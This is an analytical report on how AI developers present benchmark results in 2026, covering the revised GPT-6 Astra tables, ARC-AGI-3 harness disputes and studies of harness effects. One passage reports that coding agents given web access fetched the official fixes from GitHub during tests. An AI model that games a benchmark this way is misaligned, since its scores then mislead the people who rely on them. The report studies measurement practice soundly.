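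The fall from second to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on LMArena have nearly equal scores. The Decoder notes that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second-place ranking still misled anyone who took it as a result for the downloadable model. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets, and said quality was uneven because hosts were still setting the model up. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

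*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that LMArena let a handful of developers test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like, and that Meta tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release. If 27 variants were equally good and differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard errors above the variant's true level. Real variants differ in quality, and finding the best one is a normal part of development. But the top score will still include some luck, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 26 variants can't allow for it.

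Outside testers also made a mistake that lowered Llama 4's scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmarks, at first marked answers worded like "The best answer is A" as wrong. After it began to accept them, Llama 4 Scout, the smaller model, rose from 36 to 43 on the company's combined index, and Maverick rose from 49 to 50.

### The launches of September 2026

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, the developers reported scores of 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini, 75.4% for Muse Spark and 74.1% for Astra. Marie (2026) warns in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these scores come from partly disclosed and sometimes different set-ups, even though they look like a single ranking.

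Developers copied much of each comparison table from other sources. Google took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard and one score for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's table repeated whole sequences of figures from Anthropic's. Marie sees nothing improper in this if the source is clear and the set-up is the same. But the comparison can mislead if a developer tunes the set-up for its new model and uses a score for a rival that is older or was obtained at lower effort.

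The same model could therefore have very different scores in different tables. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table. Meta's table, in *Muse Spark*, gives 50.3% for Opus 5 and 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3. A reader who used each developer's figure for its own model would think that Muse Spark 1.3 did almost twice as well on the test as Opus 5, although Opus 5 is slightly ahead in Meta's table.

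Sometimes a footnote explains such a gap, although the reader may still not know which version of the test is fairer. Anthropic and Google reported a score of 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 70.2%. According to its footnotes, OpenAI used a subset of tasks that works offline, and its Claude scores follow the official settings rather than Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

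#### Muse Spark 1.3

Meta's headline scores for Muse Spark 1.3 came from its "max" reasoning setting, which customers couldn't use at launch because Meta was holding it back for more safety tests. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, Artificial Analysis gave the version customers could use, "xhigh", 61 on its Intelligence Index, tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Fable 5.1. Meta disclosed the setting by labelling its column "max", but buyers who relied on that column were looking at scores for a setting they couldn't use.

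Meta also compared Muse Spark with only two outside models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The comparison did not include Fable 5.1, perhaps only because that model had just come out that week, but the omission made Muse Spark look closer to the top than it did on the Artificial Analysis index.

The choice of benchmark version also mattered. Meta reported Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 88.8%. OpenAI reported the harder version 4.0, on which Sol scored 37.3%. Models that tie on version 2.1 can still score far apart on version 4.0.

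Marie complains that developers published these results with very little information about how they got them. The tables do include very little, but the documents behind them include more. Meta published a methodology that gives the sources of its comparison scores. Tenten, an agency that went through Meta's scorecard, could name the harness for the DeepSWE result (mini-SWE-agent at max effort) and reported that the Terminal-Bench result came from Meta's internal framework. It also noted that Meta had run DeepSWE itself and that the benchmark's leaderboard hadn't yet listed the score.

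#### The five metrics OpenAI revised

OpenAI published its Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern Time on 3 September, withdrew it and then put it back. Forlini compared archived copies and found that scores on five benchmarks had changed by the time the announcement returned. Some of those scores changed again later.

| Benchmark | Model | First version | After republication | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
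| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5%, with a footnote |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
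| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Two of the changes made Astra look much better for a time. Its lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, doubled from 9.8 to 19.6 points, although Astra's own score didn't change. Astra's reported hallucination rate fell by half. But the ExploitBench change helped Astra's predecessor, and the HealthBench changes helped Anthropic's models. OpenAI later restored most of the original figures. The changes that lasted did little to favor OpenAI, if that was the aim. Astra gained 0.2 points on Terminal-Bench, while on HealthBench Fable 5.1 gained 1.5 points and Opus 5 gained 1.9.

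OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Variation of that size could explain the Terminal-Bench change, but hardly the drop of almost 10 points in a rival's score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, said that such details often change in the last days before a launch. He wants developers to report what changed in the test when they revise a score.

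OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated log of changes to its text. The announcement, which far more people read, has no such log, so its revisions became known only because a reporter checked the archive.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks from 20 recent browser vulnerabilities. Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's 5.5%. A later copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* still shows the 5.5% in its table, but a footnote calls it "an artifact of the 300-turn limit in the benchmark" and reports that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is only about 3.4 times that higher figure. OpenAI had given Forlini a different explanation, saying that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy.

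#### What the Astra tables include and leave out

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) points out that none of the Astra tables include GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. The omission stands out because GDPval was the most relevant test OpenAI had for its president Greg Brockman's claim to reporters that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

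OpenAI gave no reason for leaving GDPval, its own benchmark, out of the announcement. Astra may have done badly, or OpenAI may have thought the benchmark was out of date or not had a result in time. Readers can't tell which, so the omission isn't proof of a low score. Google and Meta both reported results on GDPval-AA, a version scored by Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI published results on neither version.

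The tables include some comparisons that Astra loses. In the revised version, 27 of the 40 rows contain a score for another developer's model. Astra leads in 21 of these rows, ties in one and trails in five. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

But counting wins across the table can mislead, as one of Astra's five losses shows. Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests that OpenAI didn't choose. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, and Opus 5 and Fable 5 also beat Astra. Astra therefore ranks fourth of six on the index, although it would rank first by a wide margin on number of wins. The index ranking applies only to version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis also had to select which tests to include, but it wasn't selling any of the models.

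Eight of the 40 rows are labeled as internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't rerun. One of them is the hallucination test whose result changed twice. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions.

According to the note under the tables, scores are "the maximum at any effort", so OpenAI can report the best result from several levels of reasoning effort, and the level chosen may differ from row to row. If five levels were equally good and the chance error was 2 points, the best of the five would on average be 2.3 points too high. A rival's score from a public leaderboard may come from only one attempt. The tables also list Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses, as *Astra's AGI score came from a harness,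 not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out.

### How accurate the published numbers are

There is good evidence that developers don't simply make up their scores. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the results of its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
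|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap between the two scores by its own standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been statistically significant, and none exceeded 1.0. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by letting a model answer each question many times and counting the most common answer.

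Epoch AI's method would miss a small exaggeration. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer could add about 4 to 6 points before being flagged. Leaving out Mistral, whose score came from a third party that the company endorsed, the published score was higher in six of the seven remaining cases, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. That is about what chance could produce, but it would also fit a mild habit of reporting the better run. The comparison does rule out a large inflation for these models on this benchmark.

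It also doesn't cover every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not among the eight, and Epoch AI couldn't trace the cause of that model's 10-point gap without the prompt and the temperature. Such details can change a score drastically. Epoch AI's GPQA test requires answers in a set format, and a model that doesn't follow it gets no points even when it picks the right option. Under this rule, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. If a developer reported a much higher score for such a model, both scores could have been reported honestly, and readers would need the prompt and the marking rule to see why they differed.

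Epoch AI tested whether published scores were correct, not how developers chose which scores to publish. GPQA Diamond is a poor test for selective reporting because it was the second most popular benchmark in the survey by Baack and colleagues, and readers would notice if a major Western developer left it out. A developer can more freely choose whether to report results on the 146 benchmarks that no other developer reports, but Epoch AI's comparison included none of them.

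Meta's reported GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was within 3 points of Epoch AI's. In the same month, Meta was promoting an LMArena ranking that belonged to a different version of the model. An outsider who confirmed the GPQA score would have had no reason to trust the ranking as well.

### Reasons to leave results out

Some test records are dangerous to publish, but that isn't a reason to withhold the scores. During the ExploitBench test, Astra discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. Publishing the full record of those runs would have given attackers a working method. OpenAI did publish Astra's cyber scores from tests without its production safeguards, including 100% on the original ExploitBench, so it evidently didn't consider the scores too dangerous to release.

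Safeguards can also leave gaps in a comparison. OpenAI's tables have no Fable scores on three biology and chemistry benchmarks because, as OpenAI explains in a footnote, those models refuse most of the questions. Low scores would have suggested that the models lacked the knowledge, so it was better to leave the cells blank and give the reason in a sentence.

Test questions also need protection, because if they leak into training data with their answers, future models can memorise them and the benchmark becomes useless. Epoch AI blocks automated programs from reading its test logs and shows FrontierMath logs for only ten public questions, but it still publishes its scores and documents its settings. Keeping the questions secret therefore doesn't require hiding the harness, the token budget or the number of runs.

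Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside, because the developer can't explain what it is protecting without giving it away. A harness may be a product that took months to build, and unpublished results may reveal what a company plans to release next. This can justify withholding a harness's code, but not the fact that the developer used a special one. Much of the detail seems harmless to publish. For one coding benchmark, OpenAI published the extra instructions it had given Astra, a short paragraph about avoiding needless files and following existing conventions.

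The best reason to drop a benchmark is that it no longer measures ability well, and leaving it out then makes a table of results more informative. When every leading model scores near the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly chance. If the answer key is wrong, a higher score may even be a bad sign.

But developers don't apply this reason consistently. The Astra tables still include GPQA Diamond, on which all six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. The standard error at that level is about 1.5 points, so these scores are weak evidence of which model is best. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions that Baack and colleagues counted came after that report. MMLU, an older test of general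 knowledge, also contains many known errors. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026, eight of which reported MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

Saturated or faulty benchmarks can stay in developers' tables for years, so "the benchmark is broken" is a less convincing explanation when one disappears. Outsiders could judge that explanation better if developers announced that they were retiring a benchmark before testing their next model, because the new model's score couldn't have influenced the decision. OpenAI could have done this with GDPval, or given its reason at the launch.

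## The ARC-AGI-3 dispute: one model with two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize, the non-profit that owns the benchmark, ran both tests on the same hidden games and published both results on the day OpenAI launched the model. The case raises the question of whether a harness should count as part of the model, because the two harnesses differ mainly in how much the model remembers between moves. The dispute began in July, with an older OpenAI model.

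### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games in which the player is told neither the rules nor the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what the model receives at each step: a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a list of the moves it may make. The model has to try things, work out what the coloured shapes do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge, so facts memorised in training should help very little. People can solve all of the games.

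The score depends on how many moves the model needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the players who finished it. A model scores 100% if it finishes every level of every game in no more moves than the baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* adds that ARC Prize squares the ratio of the baseline to the model's number of moves, so a model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

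Memory matters a great deal in such games. Suppose that on move 12 the player steps on a white tile and a shape in the corner makes a quarter turn. The player reasons that the shape is a key, that the tile rotates it and that it has to match a lock on the far side. A player who remembers this steps on the tile twice more and walks to the lock. If the player has only a list of moves and pictures, they can see that the corner changed after move 12, but they have to work out again what the change meant and may step on the tile again to check, which counts against the score. People remember their own reasoning without trying, but a model has its earlier reasoning only if the harness sends it back.

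### GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8%, 13.3% and 38.3%

ARC Prize has a public set of 25 demonstration games and a semi-private set of 55, which it uses for official scores. It shows the semi-private games to models only through the model developers' own interfaces, under agreements that the developers won't keep the data. GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8% on the semi-private set in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% later that month.

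OpenAI found the low score odd, since Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how two earlier models played. OpenAI did a similar analysis of Sol and, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), attributed much of the low score to the harness.

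The official harness sent Sol the current grid and a record of past moves, with brief notes. Sol reasoned privately, sometimes at length, and replied with a move. The harness then discarded the reasoning. On the next turn, Sol had its past moves but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit, even at one character per cell. Games can run much longer, and ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game. Sol therefore lost the record of its early moves as well as the reasoning behind them. It also spent much of each game with its context nearly full, which OpenAI says slightly impairs performance.

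OpenAI replaced these two features with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. With retained reasoning, each request includes the previous response's identifier, and OpenAI's interface gives the model its earlier private reasoning along with the new grid. With compaction, Sol kept a summary of its early moves instead of losing them.

With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It used about a sixth as many output tokens, because it already had a theory of the game and needed less reasoning before each move. It finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The average could be that low even if people solved every game, because a typical player wastes moves or gives up on some levels. By that estimate, Sol was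 much closer to an ordinary player than its official score suggested.

On the public games, the settings raised Sol's score by 25 points, from 13.3% in the official harness to 38.3%, or to 2.9 times its score. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% suggests a fivefold rise, but this overstates the effect of the settings because those two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses.

The same mistake affects the comparison with Opus 5, which OpenAI's model appeared to have overtaken. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games. If the settings had also multiplied Sol's semi-private score by 2.9, Sol would have reached only about 22%. The same ratio might not hold, however, and it is puzzling that Sol did better on the public games, which ARC Prize's testing policy describes as harder. The two models also ran at different levels of reasoning effort. Sol ran at max, while ARC Prize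 tested Opus 5 only at high because, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the testing window was short.

### Which settings are fair

François Chollet proposed his rule for fair set-ups in reply to this study. The rule bars harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. It permits retained reasoning and compaction because they are general settings that every customer can use. Chollet granted that letting each developer use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he could accept that with proper reporting.

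The Decoder read this as a concession that ARC Prize's own test had put Sol at a disadvantage. ARC Prize defended its standard settings as the way to make comparisons fair. It remained unclear whether ARC Prize had accessed Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features the Claude interface already offered. If it had, the harness was nominally the same for both models but gave Claude a better memory.

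A test with Duke University shows why ARC Prize wanted to keep specialised harnesses out. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played in a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's builders had solved much of the first game themselves.

Schema, a more sophisticated harness that Zeng and colleagues built, makes the model write the game's rules as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games on which it had scored 13.3% and 38.3%. Part of that score comes from rerunning games that scored below 80 and counting the higher result. ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. Still, a reader looking for Sol's score on the public games could find any of these three figures, which span 82 points.

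Chollet's rule clearly allows OpenAI's two settings and seems to exclude Schema, but some cases fall in between. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports the vendor's own score for a general harness that developers already use in their products. The harness may not have been built for the benchmark, and customers can get it, but Chollet was talking about settings in a model developer's interface, not a whole harness.

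### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize was using both kinds of test. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context-management features the model's developer designed. For Astra, these are retained reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games at every level of reasoning effort.

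| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Chance can't explain the gap between the two harnesses. ARC Prize runs each test only once, but the scores at max effort are 36 points apart, and with 55 games the standard error of a 62.7% score is at most √(0.627 × 0.373/55), or about 6.5 points. Astra also played the same games in both harnesses. The adapter scores from low effort upwards span less than two points, so luck may have contributed to the 99.9% at high effort. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, a draft that OpenAI sent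 to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. That is the score at max effort, so OpenAI probably replaced one genuine result with a slightly better one.

The adapter also cost less at every level of reasoning effort. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter. In the Standard harness, the run at max effort was the cheapest of the six, probably because a model that is failing at a game keeps playing, and each move requires sending it another long conversation.

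With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at max effort in the Standard harness. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that retained reasoning caused most of the improvement. If Astra produced little or no private reasoning at that setting, there was little to retain, and the rise from 35.2% must have come largely from compaction or another difference between the harnesses. Runs with only retained reasoning or only compaction switched on would show how much each contributed.

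ARC Prize found that Astra wrote unusually precise notes in the Standard harness, where notes were its only memory. It invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned moves, which let it record much of its understanding. A model that writes better notes will score higher in this harness even if its reasoning about the game is no better. ARC Prize considers this part of the test, because the model has to decide what is worth keeping.

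#### The comparison with 7.8%

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and people repeated the comparison between its 99.9% score and Sol's 7.8%. Because Sol's score came from the official harness, the 92-point difference reflects changes in both the model and the harness. Constantin acknowledges that The Next Web, which published her article, had printed the comparison in its launch coverage.

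Comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8% is much fairer, because the games come from the same set, both models ran at max effort, and neither had its developer's memory features. Astra leads by about 55 points. Sol's missing adapter score would allow a second fair comparison. If that score were around 22%, a loose estimate from the public games, Astra would lead by about 78 points with the adapter. Astra would then be far ahead in either harness, but by less than the 92 points that readers saw.

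Even the better comparison assumes that the official harness of July was the same as the Standard harness of September. In July, OpenAI described a harness in which brief notes accompany past moves and the oldest messages drop out. In September, ARC Prize described notes that the model can keep throughout the game. These may be two descriptions of the same software, or the notes may have become longer-lasting in between. ARC Prize's September post mentions no change. ARC Prize did reword the default prompt to invite models to carry context forward, but its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced that around the start of June, before Sol's test. Anyone can compare the two versions of the code, which is public, but running Sol again would be more convincing.

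The budget may have differed too. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, and after Opus 4.8 exceeded that limit in the spring, ARC Prize planned a hard limit per game. All twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than $10,000. If ARC Prize held Sol to the limit in July, the Astra run that scored 62.7% had a budget at least 2.6 times as large. Some of the 55 points could then reflect games left unfinished because Sol's budget ran out.

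Constantin's headline overstates the harness's role by crediting it, and not the model, with the 99.9%. Sol had the same two settings in OpenAI's July test but scored only 38.3%, on games that ordinary people find manageable. The settings raise the score of a model that can work out the rules on its own.

Training on similar puzzles may also have raised the scores, and the results from either harness can't show by how much. Developers have had time for such training because ARC-AGI-3's format has been public since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained on the actual tasks. But if training on similar puzzles helped Astra, it would explain part of Astra's lead over Sol in the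 Standard harness.

### GPT-6.2 and the gap that remained

OpenAI released its next generation of models in November 2026. The newsletter thezvi reprints an ARC Prize post that lists the best score for each of the two new models in each harness, with rounded costs.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, $26,098 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, $24,200 | 100.0%, $4,100 |
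| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9%, $5,500 | 98.2%, $1,500 |

ARC Prize's own list, *Results*, confirms the 100% score. It includes only one ARC-AGI-3 score for the whole GPT-6.2 family, so this report relies on the reprinted post for the other three new scores.

Astra's best adapter run became 78% cheaper in under three months, while its best Standard run became only 7% cheaper and still scored about 30 points lower than the adapter run. The choice of harness therefore still matters, even with better models. The Standard harness has also become more informative for comparing models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both score near the maximum in the adapter, less than 2 points apart, but they are 15 points apart in the Standard harness.

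ARC Prize promised in September to label the harness for each result, and its testing policy includes the same promise, but the list of results doesn't have these labels. It shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. Fable is about 2 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra if its score comes from an adapter, but 27 points ahead if it comes from the Standard harness. An adapter is more likely, because the list shows OpenAI's adapter score, but a buyer who has only the list can't be sure.

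### What rival models' adapters would show

OpenAI can fairly claim that its diagnosis in July was right. ARC Prize has since found a large benefit from the same two features on games that OpenAI doesn't publish or control. Customers can switch these features on, so the adapter score is more realistic for them. OpenAI could also argue that retained reasoning makes the test fairer, because ARC Prize's policy is to test people and machines under the same procedure as far as possible, and no human player had to forget every thought after each move. However, the players couldn't run code. Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners in a harness called PRO-LONG, and ARC Prize treats the harness's results as the joint work of the model and its tools.

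ARC Prize's claim for the Standard harness is narrower but still sound. The harness puts models from different developers behind one interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra can't yet do so reliably. However, ARC Prize can't claim that a minimal interface treats all models alike. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it may hurt their performance more than that of a model trained differently.

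Retained reasoning and compaction can reasonably be counted as part of the model because they give back to it only what it has already seen and thought, in full or in summary, whereas Schema adds a method that people devised. If OpenAI's memory features are part of Astra, then Anthropic's are part of Claude and Google's are part of Gemini, and a fair comparison has to include them all. Live Science describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, which is true only of OpenAI's features. ARC Prize defines the harness by whatever features each provider has designed, so rivals can have adapters of their own.

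The useful experiment would be to run each leading model in both harnesses, on the same semi-private games and with the same spending limit, and compare the gains (adapter score minus Standard score). The gain was 37 points for GPT-6 Astra, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 43 for GPT-6.2 Sol. If Claude and Gemini models of similar strength gained about as much, the Standard harness would understate every model's ability but rank the models fairly. If they gained only 5 or 10 points from well-made adapters, the Standard harness would have held back OpenAI's models in particular, and the July complaint would be stronger than Chollet allowed in his reply.

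The newest models are poor subjects for this, because a model that scores near 100% in its adapter has no room to show a larger gain. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be better because both scored well below the maximum in July. Sol's semi-private adapter score would also supply the figure missing from the comparison with Astra.

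## How much the set-up changes scores and rankings

Whether a ranking survives a new set-up depends on how far the models' scores move together. In simplified form, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) relates a model's scores in two harnesses like this:

new score ≈ α × old score + β + ε(model)

α and β are the same for all models, so as long as α is positive, they rescale or shift the scores without changing the ranking. Only ε, which differs from model to model, can change the ranking. Suppose models A and B score 60 and 52 in the old harness, and the new one adds 10 points to every score (α = 1, β = 10). If ε is zero for both, they score 70 and 62. If the new harness suits A badly (ε = −6) and B well (ε = +4), they score 64 and 66, and B leads.

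The paper concludes that changing the harness approximately preserves the ranking even when the scores change. It argues that a harness can hardly lift a weak model past a much stronger one on a hard benchmark. That is plausible, but many decisions are between models only a few points apart, and a small difference in how the harness affects each model can reverse their order.

### Changing the harness

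Most comparisons of harnesses run each combination of model and harness once, so they can't separate the effect of the harness from random variation between runs. To measure this variation, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified tasks in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source coding product) and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. The models had no internet access, because in early runs with web access 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the official fix from GitHub.

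These are the pass rates on the 45 hardest tasks, averaged over the runs of each combination:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% |

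The average score across the seven models differs by at most 1.5 points between harnesses, so no harness raises or lowers scores much overall. Opus 5.5 comes first in all three harnesses, and the two Qwen models come last. The order changes only in the middle, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is fourth in mini-SWE-agent but a clear second in OpenCode.

A test like this with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Liu and Han therefore ran four of the models on nearly all the remaining tasks, about 445. On these tasks, the four models ranked in the same order in every harness. Comparing pairs of harnesses on each model gave twelve score differences, and for eight of them the 90% confidence interval excluded anything larger than 5 points. On the hard tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as running the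 same harness again.

The largest exception on the bigger set was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. Many of its answers had hit the output limit, and OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue after that. Because this lowers the scores of wordy models but not terse ones, it can change their ranking.

#### Why other studies report larger effects

Some published spreads are far larger. Liu and Han cite a study in which five harnesses running the same model were 27.4 points apart. But one of those harnesses scored 19.1% when the testers connected it to the benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, so the adapter can affect a score more than the choice of harness does.

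*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a position paper, collects other large cases. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder counterpart to SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR found no such advantage when it ran the same model in Claude Code on METR's own tasks, so a harness's benefit on one benchmark needn't carry over to another. The paper also reports swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on SWE-bench Verified Mini. With that benchmark's 50 tasks, the standard error of a difference between two scores is at most about 10 points, so chance can't explain a swing that large, but a broken connection might.

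Weaker models seem to depend more on their harness. Epoch AI puts the largest effect of the harness on SWE-bench Verified at 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking and 11 for GPT-5. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. With a pass mark of 0.8, models with higher average scores varied less from harness to harness, with a correlation of −0.73. When only full marks counted as a pass, the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. A strong model may reach a decent answer in any harness but still depend on the harness to get the last few details right.

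When capable models run in mature, properly connected harnesses, scores usually differ by 0 to 5 points, though the difference reaches 10 to 15 for particular pairings. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by more than 35 points, which is extreme even compared with other large gaps.

#### What 15 tasks can show

Tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, comes with four harnesses, and a tester picks one by changing a single flag in the command that starts the test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in all four harnesses on the same 15 retail tasks. Changing the flag from "tool-calling" to "react" cut GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400, or from ten solved tasks to six.

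Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.733 on its first run in the tool-calling harness and 0.867 on a second run with the same set-up, solving 11 tasks and then 13. This difference, which was due to chance alone, was half as large as the change the flag made to GPT-4o's score.

On 15 tasks, a score of 0.667 has a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.91. Comparing the harnesses task by task is slightly more informative. GPT-4o solved six tasks only with tool-calling and two only with react. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 29% of the time. With eight tasks solved under just one harness, only an eight-to-zero split would be significant at the 5% level.

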